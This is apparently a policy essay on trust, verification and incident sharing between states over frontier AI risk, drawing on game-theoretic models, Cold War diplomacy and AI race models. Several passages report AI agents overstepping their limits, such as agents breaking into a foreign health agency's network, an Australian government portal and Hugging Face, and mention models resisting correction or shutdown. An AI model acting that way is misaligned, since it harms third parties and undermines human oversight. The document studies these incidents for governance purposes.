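# Trust and Information Flows Between States and International Institutions in Coordinating Responses to AI Risk

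## What states need to know about frontier AI, and who holds the information

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents that run on them. A general-purpose model can write text and code, answer scientific questions and analyze documents. An agent is such a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and enough freedom to work through a task of many steps on its own. A developer is a company that trains frontier models, and its home government is the government of the country where it is based.

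Some dangers of frontier AI are severe and cross borders. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists models that can help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon, models that can attack computer networks, and models that resist attempts to correct them or switch them off. Developers train a model in one country and sell access to it in many others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that harm can therefore occur far from where the developer built the system. The report also describes how a flaw in one model can surface at once in different products that rely on it, such as those used by a hospital, a bank and a school.

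The choices that matter most are made during training. Whether a model can produce sexual imagery of children, an example from Schwab and colleagues, depends on its training data and safety tuning, but people can use a model with that ability wherever it is available. The governments of those places had no part in those choices and usually did not see the evidence behind them. To respond, alone or together, they first have to find out from someone else what happened and decide whether to believe that account.

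### Where the evidence sits

Most of that evidence sits with a few companies in the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, credits the United States with 50 "notable" models in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with 5. (The chapter's web page gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China, without explaining the difference.) Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models worldwide, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42. These counts are only a rough guide to who leads, because "notable" is a looser category than "frontier" and a model can qualify by being widely cited. The United States and China also control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems, according to an estimate repeated in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft that has not been peer reviewed. The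 draft calls these two countries "producer states" and all others, to varying degrees, "dependent states".

Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems they found and how the model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues found that much of this information stays inside the company, and that the leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything they sell. Companies keep some of it secret for ordinary reasons, such as intellectual property and security, but the secrecy is growing. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training dataset for several of their largest models. A foreign government cannot get the information by building a copy, because state-of-the-art models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. If the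 trend Bengio and colleagues report continues, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Even access to a finished model depends on the producer state. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski note that government users in allied countries lost access without warning. A ministry studying those models for itself would have had to stop.

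Outsiders can still learn some things for themselves. When a developer discloses nothing, analysts can estimate the computing power used to train a model from its hardware and architecture. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which lets anyone with enough hardware test the models. On July 23, 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, the British and American government institutes that evaluate advanced AI published a joint assessment of its hacking ability, without needing information from the Chinese government. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But governments can learn little from testing a released model about what went wrong in training, what the developer plans to release next,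 or what the developer's AI agents did last month.

### Five kinds of information

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, recommends mandatory reporting by domestic developers on capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles. It also recommends that governments track progress in other countries. For sharing across borders, this information falls into five kinds, which differ in who holds them and in how much the holder loses by sharing them.

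Scientific findings are the least sensitive kind of information that states need. Universities, companies and public institutes publish research on what models can do and how they fail, and any government with competent staff can read it. Secrecy is a smaller problem here than gaps in the science itself. Even developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and *The Closing Window* observes that benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) often miss important capabilities.

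Test methods and results are somewhat more sensitive. A result measures how well a model did at a task such as breaking into a simulated network. The method is the set of tasks, the scoring and the techniques that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. Developers hold most of both, and testing institutes hold a share that depends largely on the developers' consent. Publishing a full method is also risky, because a good test of weapons knowledge may itself contain weapons knowledge. Rules in jurisdictions that host no frontier developer do little to spread the results. Schwab and colleagues counted 136 legal and policy provisions on evaluation in twenty such jurisdictions, including the European Union. Ninety of them provide for self-assessment, while only 30 allow for an independent tester.

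An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm. The developer usually has the fullest record in its logs. The victim may have another part of the record, or may not know that anything happened. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the twenty jurisdictions in their count, outside the EU, has a binding duty in force for model providers to report serious incidents. The count excludes the United States and China, where most of the reports would have to come from.

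Intelligence is what a state learns about another state's AI through its own, often secret, means, such as satellite images of data centers, records of chip purchases, intercepted messages, or informants inside laboratories. National intelligence services hold this information and are reluctant to share it even with allies, because a precise warning can reveal where it came from.

Once states had promised each other something, such as not to train models above an agreed size, they would need proof of compliance. The party that made the promise holds the evidence, which includes chip records, training logs and model weights, but this is also the information it most wants to protect. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) judge in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential weights.

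### A message from state A to state B

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a developer in state A reviews the logs of a training run and finds that several agents, stuck on a research task, used an exposed password to enter the network of a health agency in state B. Nobody told them to, and state B has not noticed. Similar incidents have happened. UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health-statistics portal in June 2026 and that the company did not notify the authorities until September.

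Ideally, information would go from the developer to the government of state A, then to the government of state B, either directly or through an international body, and state B would respond. Each link depends on whether the sender has the information, whether it is willing to share it, and whether the receiver will believe it.

**From the developer to its home government.** The developer may not notice an incident, or may misread it. Many agents run at once, and a log can show a successful login without showing that it was unauthorized. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI at first treated its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly as a security matter and only later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned" (unapproved) strategies. The developer may also be unwilling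 to report an incident, since a report can bring lawsuits, an investigation and a delayed product. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which promises only to "aim to share relevant information" with the authorities even where the company judges that a model seriously endangers the public and that its safeguards do not contain the danger. One break-in at a foreign health agency might never meet that bar. The White House has since taken a firmer line and called reporting a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, a third-hand account, mentions neither monitoring nor sanctions. To check what a developer reports, officials in state A can ask for the logs or have their testing institute run the same agents again, if they have the staff and the access.

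State A's officials now know only what the developer wrote down, which may not include whose network was affected. They also have reasons to hesitate before notifying an international body or contacting state B directly. They would be admitting poor control over a national champion, showing a rival how capable A's AI agents have become, and giving B a grievance. They would also be alerting B to a weakness in its network that A's own spies might prefer to leave open. An international body that receives a notice can rarely check it and may have to take A's word.

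Whoever carries the notice to state B has to know whom to call and how much of the notice they may pass on. A direct line is quicker than an international body but serves only the two states it connects. The hard part is getting B to believe the message. A government would also say "Our company's software broke in by accident" if B were about to catch its spies, and it is an easy claim to make. B will interpret the message in light of what it already thinks of A.

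After receiving the message, state B must reach the health agency, check the agency's logs if they still exist, close the gap, and decide whether to accept the explanation, ask for more information or retaliate. Its decision affects whether developers in state A report later incidents. If B publishes the notice and expels a diplomat, the next developer in A that finds something in its logs will conclude that it is safer not to report it.

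The longer the chain, the less likely the message is to get through. If each of the three handovers before the response succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the message gets through about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

Information sometimes reaches states and affected organizations without passing through the usual intermediaries. OpenAI wrote directly to dozens of affected organizations, some of them public agencies. The research group Transluce told the Canadian government about suspected agent attacks on the national archives, though Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) notes that the group could not confidently link the attacks to OpenAI. Bypassing a party that is reluctant to share information can also mean bypassing the party that holds the logs.

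Even the vocabulary for such incidents is new. In October 2026, voluntary guidance from three US agencies defined "control incidents" as significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight without direction from an operator or an adversary. The invented break-in would fit if it counts as significant. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, argues that countries still have no common record of such failures and near misses.

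### The main institutions

Several bodies could supply, check or carry parts of such a message.

- The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models that developers choose to submit to it.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the American testing institute.
- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) connects national testing institutes; until December 2025 it was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.
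- The European AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and receives reports of serious incidents from their providers.
- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards.
- The *International AI Safety Report* reviews the science, with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organizations.
- The UN has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, for evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, for discussion among governments.

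Most AI evaluation bodies have little power. Schwab and colleagues found such bodies in eleven jurisdictions, but only the EU had one that could act on its findings.

### Trust, confidence-building and verification

Diplomats often use these words loosely, as if each were a quantity of goodwill. The break-in helps to keep them apart.

Trust is a state's belief that another state will cooperate even when it could cheat, and it can be expressed as a probability. If state B thinks there is a 70 percent chance that state A would report such a break-in honestly when it could keep quiet, B's trust in A on this matter is 0.7. B might assign a much lower probability to A keeping a promise about military AI.

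A confidence-building measure is a limited step, such as a notice, a visit or a hotline, meant to reduce misunderstanding without restricting what states may build. Suppose states A and B had agreed a year earlier to name duty officers and to tell each other within a day about agents that stray across the border. A's notice would then reach the right officer in a form B recognizes, and B would be less likely to mistake a stray agent for the start of an attack. The agreement would not limit what A's developer could build or prevent A from lying.

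Verification means checking another party's claim without relying on its honesty. State B can compare the times and addresses in state A's notice with its own network logs. If they match, B has confirmed that part of the account, even if it distrusts A. But B cannot tell from its logs whether anyone in state A gave the order. To verify that, it would need reliable evidence from inside the developer, which is a much bigger request. Without that evidence, B has to decide whether to trust A's account.

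### Two coordination problems

Now suppose both states host developers and are considering a pact to report break-ins to each other. Whether trust is enough to make the pact work depends on what each side wants.

In an assurance problem, also called a stag hunt, each state wants to cooperate if the other does. Both states most want an honest exchange of reports, and each holds back only because it fears being the one state that discloses its failures. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state gains by cheating whatever the other does, and its best outcome is to read the other's reports while hiding its own. The invented figures below show how much one state values each outcome.

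| Problem | Own choice | Other side reports | Other side conceals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Report | 3 | 0 |
| Assurance | Conceal | 2 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Report | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Conceal | 4 | 1 |

Let *p* be the level of trust, meaning the chance that the other side reports. Reporting is worth 3*p* on average in both problems. In the assurance problem, concealing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so reporting is the better choice when *p* exceeds one half. Anything that raises trust above that level, such as a hotline, can be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, concealing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which beats 3*p* at every level of trust, so the pact needs a change in the payoffs. If verification exposed half of all concealed incidents and exposure carried a 3-point penalty, concealing would lose 1.5 points on average, and reporting would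 become the better choice whatever the other side did.

Governments cannot directly observe each other's payoffs, and the published evidence on AI is consistent with both an assurance problem and a motive to cheat. Bengio and colleagues write that countries may hesitate over safety measures that slow their own developers, particularly if they see others not taking comparable steps, which suggests an assurance problem. They also write that governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of economic and strategic importance, which gives each a motive to cheat. State B cannot tell from State A's silence whether A is nervous or is concealing information for gain. If B guesses wrong, it may offer a hotline to a government that conceals for gain, which will not change that government's behavior, or demand inspections from a nervous one, which may then conclude that B is after its secrets.

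## How trust between states forms and breaks down

Governments cannot see each other's payoffs, so they have to infer them from behavior. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) models this process. In the model, a trustworthy state would rather return cooperation than exploit it, as in the assurance problem, while an untrustworthy state would rather exploit it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Each state knows its own type but not the other's, and its trust is the probability it assigns to the other being trustworthy.

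Two trustworthy states can still become rivals if each wrongly suspects the other. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. One state arms to protect itself, the other sees this as a threat and arms in response, and both end up less secure than before.

### The threshold

Whether a trustworthy state cooperates depends on four payoffs. It gets *R* if both states cooperate, *T* if it exploits the other, *P* if neither cooperates, and *S* if it cooperates while the other cheats. For a trustworthy state, *R* is the largest payoff and *S* the smallest.

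Suppose a trustworthy partner will cooperate and an untrustworthy one will cheat. At a level of trust *p*, cooperating is worth *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* on average, and refusing is worth *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*. Cooperating is at least as good when *p*(*R* − *T*) ≥ (1 − *p*)(*P* − *S*), which rearranges to:

*p* ≥ (*P* − *S*) / ((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*))

A state loses *P* − *S* by cooperating with a cheat, and gains *R* − *T* by cooperating with an honest partner instead of exploiting it. With *R* = 4, *T* = 3, *P* = 2 and *S* = 0, the threshold for cooperating is 2 / (1 + 2), or two thirds. If two honest states each see a 60 percent chance that the other is honest, both will refuse to cooperate, and each will get 2 instead of 4.

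A state can cross the threshold if its trust rises or the threshold falls. If early warning of cheating raised *S* from 0 to 1, a trust level of 0.5 would be enough. If cheating could leave the victim far behind in a decisive technology, lowering *S* to −4, the state would need a trust level of about 0.86.

### How a signal changes belief

If trustworthy states always take some action and untrustworthy ones take it with probability *q*, a state that sees the action should revise its trust from *p* to *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). For example, if half of 200 governments are trustworthy and *q* is 0.25, all 100 trustworthy governments and 25 of the others take the action. Since 100 of those 125 are trustworthy, trust rises from 0.5 to 0.8, past the threshold of two thirds. If *q* is 1, all 200 take the action and trust stays at 0.5.

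Declarations alone do little to change trust between states because their *q* is close to 1. A government can easily say that it develops AI responsibly, whatever it intends. State A's message about the accidental break-in at the health agency has the same weakness.

A public promise of restraint gains some credibility if breaking it brings a penalty. The University of Hong Kong's page *Professor Kai QUEK* summarizes experiments in which Quek, a political scientist there, found that leaders lose support at home when they enter a conflict after promising not to fight. This penalty depends on an audience that hears of the breach and can punish it, and promises about secret AI projects may have no such audience.

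A state's willingness to make a sacrifice does not by itself show that it is trustworthy. If trustworthy and untrustworthy states would lose and gain equally from an action, both will act alike. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that reassurance depends on trustworthy states being more willing than untrustworthy ones to run risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. Both kinds of state lose if they cooperate and the other side cheats, but an untrustworthy state that cooperates also gives up a chance to exploit the other side.

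### How large the first step should be

In Kydd's two-round model, two states face one issue, see what the other did, and then face a second, usually larger issue. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the game dollar payoffs. In the second round, a trustworthy player receives $1 if both cooperate, $0.67 if it exploits the other's cooperation, $0.33 if neither cooperates, and nothing if only it cooperates. An untrustworthy player receives $1 for exploiting the other and $0.67 if both cooperate, and the other payoffs are the same. First-round payoffs are these amounts multiplied by α, so an α of 0.2 makes the first issue one fifth as valuable as the second.

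These payoffs determine when an untrustworthy player will stop pretending to be honest. Cheating in the first round earns it an extra α/3, whoever its partner is. Pretending to be honest lets it exploit a trustworthy partner later, earning $1 instead of $0.33, but it has only a probability *p* of meeting such a partner. It therefore cheats in the first round when α is greater than 2*p*.

A trustworthy player who cooperates first gains α/3 if the partner is honest and loses α/3 if the partner cheats. It also has a probability *p* of reaching second-round cooperation, which is worth another $0.67. It is therefore willing to cooperate first as long as α(1 − 2*p*) is no greater than 2*p*.

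With a trust of one third, any first issue worth between two thirds of the second and twice the second satisfies both conditions, and cooperation on it proves that a player is trustworthy. With a trust of one tenth, the first issue must be worth between 0.20 and 0.25 times the second. Kydd concluded that honest states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. In practice, a government that slightly misjudged a very suspicious rival would miss this narrow range and offer either a gesture small enough for a cheat to copy or a dangerously large concession.

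### How trust breaks down

The same calculation also shows how trust falls. Suppose state B assigns a probability of 0.7 to state A reporting break-ins honestly, then discovers one that A did not report. If honest governments miss 10 percent of break-ins and dishonest ones hide 60 percent, B's trust falls to 0.28. If honest governments miss 40 percent because developers keep poor logs, B's trust falls only to 0.61.

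A government with poor monitoring thus has a better excuse for its silence, but other governments also learn less from that silence when nothing has gone wrong. An autonomous agent makes the problem worse because its conduct can look like a decision by its home government. When the Australian government learned in September 2026 about an intrusion that had happened in June, it could not tell from the delay alone whether someone had hidden the event or nobody had understood it.

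### Three routes to trust

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a procedure he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One government announces a small concession in advance, carries it out on schedule in a form the rival can check, and invites a reply without making the concession conditional on one. The government keeps making concessions for some time even if the rival doesn't reply, keeps enough force to retaliate, and makes larger concessions when the rival responds.

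Osgood's small opening steps limit the damage if the rival exploits them. But a rival that plans to cheat later can take small steps too, so most of the evidence of its intentions has to come from later steps.

Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions can help states cooperate. States with common interests may fail to cooperate because bargaining takes a lot of effort and each lacks reliable information about the others. An institution can set a standard of conduct, collect information on who meets it, and bring the same governments together repeatedly, so that a government that cheats now loses out in later dealings. The prospect of that loss lowers *T*, and early detection raises *S*. Keohane mainly studied economic cooperation among wealthy market democracies, which shared more interests than rivals in an arms race do. An institution that relies on its members'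 reports also cannot supply information they withhold.

In *Trusting Enemies* (2018), Nicholas Wheeler argued that a leader may need to trust a counterpart before reading that counterpart's signals correctly, because even costly actions remain open to hostile interpretations. This reverses the usual order, in which signals come first and trust follows. Face-to-face meetings can create a bond in which each leader comes to see the other's fear as genuine. One of his cases also shows that such a bond may do little to constrain other people. The Indian prime minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee met his Pakistani counterpart Nawaz Sharif at Lahore in February 1999. Within months Pakistani forces had crossed the Line of Control at Kargil, and the two countries were fighting.

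### Gorbachev's concessions, 1985 to 1989

The end of the Cold War offers a test of all these accounts, because Soviet concessions grew over time and American officials revealed a good deal about how they interpreted them.

In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests, then extended the halt to about 18 months while the United States went on testing. The halt closely resembled Osgood's procedure, but American officials dismissed it as propaganda and pointed out that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests. A state with hostile plans could have made the same pause without giving up much.

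The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 was harder to dismiss. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles, more than twice the American number, and let American inspectors into its missile sites. A year later Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. Later that year communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, and Gorbachev did not send the army to save them.

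The following figures are invented, and show only how such a sequence could work on an observer whose trust starts at 0.20.

| Soviet step | Chance that a hostile state would also take it | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test halt, 1985 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Missile treaty, 1987 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| Troop cuts, 1988 | 0.4 | 0.66 |
| Restraint in Eastern Europe, 1989 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

American opinion of the Soviet Union moved in roughly this uneven way. In Moscow in May 1988, Ronald Reagan said that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era. But his successor, George H. W. Bush, began 1989 with a long policy review, and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said publicly that the Cold War was not over. Bush did not commit himself to faster arms negotiations until the Malta summit in December, after the Berlin Wall had opened.

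Osgood's sequence fits these years, though the easiest small steps changed few minds. Keohane's argument explains part of the missile treaty's effect, since inspections let Washington see the missiles destroyed. But the arms control institutions that existed throughout the 1970s did not stop relations from collapsing at the end of that decade. The pause in 1989 supports Wheeler's view that the trust between Reagan and Gorbachev was partly personal. It also shows the risk of basing a lasting agreement on such a bond, because a new president started again from a lower level of trust.

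The failing Soviet economy could also explain the concessions, since a hostile government short of money might have cut its army and left Afghanistan too. The weaker the Soviet Union looked, the more likely it seemed that even a hostile government would take those steps, and the less they revealed about its intentions. Abandoning Eastern Europe is harder to explain this way, because it gave up the buffer that Soviet leaders had held since 1945 and could not easily be undone.

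### The realist objection

Realists in international relations doubt that this kind of learning can go far enough. John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that no state can be certain of another's intentions, and that peaceful intentions today may turn hostile under a later government. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2015), Rosato concluded that neither a state's domestic character nor its behavior is a reliable guide to its intentions. In a 2021 book, he extended the argument to the end of the Cold War, the case most favorable to his critics, and held that the superpowers still mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage.

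Realists also doubt that costly signals can build trust. In their view, a revealing concession is too dangerous for a frightened state, and if a state feels safe enough to make one, its rivals can safely copy it, so the concession proves nothing. Yoder and Haynes call this a "Goldilocks problem" because the conditions have to be just right, which realists think is rare.

*Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2016) is a reply to Rosato. The main reply that follows from Kydd's model is that cooperation does not require certainty. With the payoffs above, a state needs to believe there is a two-thirds chance that its partner is honest. If it treats a one-in-three chance of hostility as a certainty, it gives up the larger gain from cooperating with a partner that is probably honest. The model also answers the Goldilocks problem, because the two-round game always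 contains some range of stakes that separates the types. Yoder and Haynes add that a formal model sometimes cited in support of the realist side allows states to communicate only by costless talk, so it does not address the argument about costly actions.

The reply is weaker against Mearsheimer's point about the future, because the states in Kydd's model keep the same type from one round to the next, while real governments change. Yoder and Haynes point to later models, some of them their own, in which reassurance remains possible as power shifts between states, but a change of leader is a different problem. An agreement that exposes its members only a little at a time leaves them with less to lose if a partner's next government is hostile.

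### A laboratory test

Yoder and Haynes then tested whether people behave as the model implies. They recruited 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, for 18 sessions at Purdue University. A computer paired them at random, gave each a "benign" or "hostile" set of payoffs, and told them the chance that their partner was benign (one third, one half or two thirds). After the first round, each participant guessed their partner's type, earning $0.50 if correct, and said how confident they were.

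The signals worked in the direction Kydd had described. Benign players sent fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative signals when the first issue was worth a fifth of the second, so cooperation revealed little. Their share rose to nearly 85 percent when the first issue was worth twice the second. Participants also raised their trust more after cooperation at higher stakes. Pairs of benign players cooperated in the second round most often when first-round stakes were intermediate.

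The model predicts that two benign players will always cooperate in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, but actual players cooperated much less often. With all levels of initial trust combined, the highest cooperation rate was just over 40 percent. At the highest level of trust, it reached 54 percent. At the lowest, even with intermediate stakes, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time.

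Part of the reason was excessive pessimism. Where cooperating in the first round was the better choice for benign players, they refused 43 percent of the time. In one high-trust condition, cooperation was worth an average of $0.91 to them, compared with $0.65 for refusal. Those who refused judged their partners correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes conclude that assuming the worst is a poor rule for a rational state, although it describes fairly well how some people decide.

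Students in experiments play for small sums, while a minister's mistake may endanger a country, but the two groups may behave more alike than this difference suggests. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that political scientists overstate the difference between the two. In a large experiment on how people judge an adversary's willingness to fight, Carly Wayne, Kertzer and others found that groups revised their first impressions less than individuals did. That finding bears only indirectly on reassurance, but a ministry that forms its view of a rival's AI program in a committee may be slow to change it.

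### Public opinion in the United States and China

The security dilemma might ease if each side knew how it looked to the other. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tested this idea in *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024). They ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States, in which each public judged the other country. As the treatment, they asked respondents to consider matters from the rival's perspective.

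Respondents in both countries reasoned in ways that can produce a security dilemma, and this pattern was stronger among Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but often toward escalation. It could backfire when people perceived a threat to their country's identity or goals. A possible explanation is that people rely on their existing beliefs about the other side when they imagine its point of view. Respondents who already think the other government is hostile may only imagine in more detail how it would attack.

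Quek and Mark Bell got a similarly discouraging result from surveys in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023. They reminded respondents of factors that should make a rival less frightening, including trade ties, nuclear weapons, the ability to tell offensive arms from defensive ones, and the other side's own fear. HKU reports that none of these reminders easily reduced the sense of threat.

Other evidence on perspective-taking is more favorable. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reanalyzes survey data from the two countries in the context of the South China Sea dispute. It reports that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation, though nationalism predicted hawkish views more consistently. The effect seems to vary with the dispute and with what people already believe. Abbe (2026), a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each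 other, also treats empathy as a remedy with risks.

Public opinion affects how politically difficult it is to make concessions, though it does not decide what either government does. In a 2015 survey experiment in China, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked about a leader who made concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval rose above the baseline when the leader cited the harm conflict would do to China's development or accepted UN mediation, and fell below it when he backed down under an American military threat. A proposal to share information about AI incidents might therefore find more support in Beijing as a joint safety measure than as a response to American sanctions.

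### The 2023 list of measures for AI

Osgood was writing about nuclear weapons. In 2023 OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop to adapt Cold War diplomatic tools to AI, aiming to reduce misunderstandings between states over accidents, escalation and the spread of weapons. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) presents the results, with contributors from Anthropic, Microsoft and several research centers.

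Governments and developers have since taken up much of the list, though mostly at home or among allies.

| Measure | Adoption by October 2026 | Would a state that intends to cheat avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Washington announced an AI-incident channel with Beijing in September 2026 | No. Either side can leave a call unanswered |
| Incident sharing | Partial. The EU requires reports from model providers; US guidance on control incidents is voluntary | Yes, if reports cover embarrassing failures and the other side can check them |
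| System cards | Routine at several leading developers | No. The developer chooses what to disclose |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Partial. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025 | No. A covert operation can simply leave the label off |
| Collaborative red teaming (joint attempts to make a model fail) | The British and American testing institutes have worked together | Yes, if a rival's testers can examine an unreleased model |
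| Table-top exercises | Mostly unofficial | Rarely. Officials can conceal their real plans |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Partial. The UK institute released its testing software in 2024 | Rarely, unless the material reveals secret capabilities |

Shoker and colleagues recommended confidence-building measures partly because they are often voluntary and easy for governments to change or discard. States that would not risk their credibility on a treaty may join such a measure. By Kydd's reasoning, the same features make joining a weak signal of trustworthiness, because a state that intends to cheat can also join easily and leave when it likes.

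System cards set out a model's intended uses, limits and safety test results. They spread quickly because a developer can publish one without giving anyone access to the model, but without that access, outsiders have trouble checking them. Shoker and colleagues note that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. Companies also share safety research fairly readily because they can keep the work that improves performance to themselves. The shared research is useful to foreign scientists, but sharing it is poor evidence of restraint.

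A hotline or an agreed format for incident reports can reduce the loss from misplaced trust even if neither government learns much from it about the other's intentions. But one side can refuse a hotline call, as China's military did in February 2023 when the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, called during the dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States. Shoker and colleagues cite one researcher's explanation that Chinese officers fear blame for a mistake more than they value avoiding escalation.

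Incident sharing could reveal more about intentions, because a government that hides dangerous projects has more to fear from it. The workshop left open what counts as an incident, why anyone would report one, and how to ensure accuracy while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. The answers determine whether incident sharing is a costly signal. A state that selects its own incidents can report minor failures and look candid, but concealment becomes risky if it must also report any event that another member might find in its network logs.

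Quek's work on costly signals suggests more ways for states to make their commitments credible. Sunk costs are incurred at once and cannot be recovered, while tied hands impose a cost only if the sender breaks its word. Quek also identified installment costs, which continue into the future, and reducible costs, which the sender can later offset through its own conduct. In his experiments, every type improved credibility when the cost was high, and reducible costs did so even when it was low. A state might tie its hands with a law that punishes developers for hiding cross-border incidents. It might accept an installment cost by funding regular joint tests, or a reducible one by building monitoring systems that offset part of their cost when the state uses them to catch failures at home.

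*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applied these categories to AI. One of its examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a comparable product, which gave up an early commercial lead. Outsiders could see that sacrifice only afterward. A government that halted a secret training run would sacrifice more, but a rival government would learn nothing from this unless it could verify that the run had existed and had stopped.

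Of the measures on the 2023 list, joint testing of unreleased models comes closest to a concession that a cheating state would refuse, because it would reveal capabilities the state meant to surprise others with. It would also frighten an honest state, which might lose trade secrets or reveal weaknesses to a rival's spies. Giving foreign testers the model weights would probably be too risky for either Washington or Beijing. A smaller first step would be to give them supervised access shortly before release to run an agreed set of tests, such as whether an agent stays within its assigned network. When trust is very low, there may be few concessions that are small enough for one side to risk and large enough to impress the other, and even this step could fail on either count.

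## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes an AI race safer

If Washington and Beijing tested each other's unreleased AI models, each would also learn how far ahead or behind it was. In models of ordinary arms races, where states build more weapons of a familiar kind, knowing more about a rival's strength tends to reduce the danger. In a race to build a new technology, this knowledge can increase the danger, because a competitor that learns its rival is close may neglect safety to win.

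### Why openness can add to the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of an AI race. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

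A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can concede, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. To overtake, it must choose a safety level just below *s* − *D*, and winning is then worth just under *s* − *D*. Conceding is at least as good when:

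(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*

The leader chooses the highest level of safety it can have without losing, which is *D*/*e*, or 1 if that is greater than 1. The paper gives the same rule.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses safety of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. The laggard would get 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by conceding and slightly less than 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 by overtaking, so it concedes. With enmity of 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent. If the teams are level, the winner takes no precautions.

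To find the risk before anyone knows how close the race will be, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A higher μ means that skill matters more and corner-cutting less. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
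| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% | 64% | 49% |

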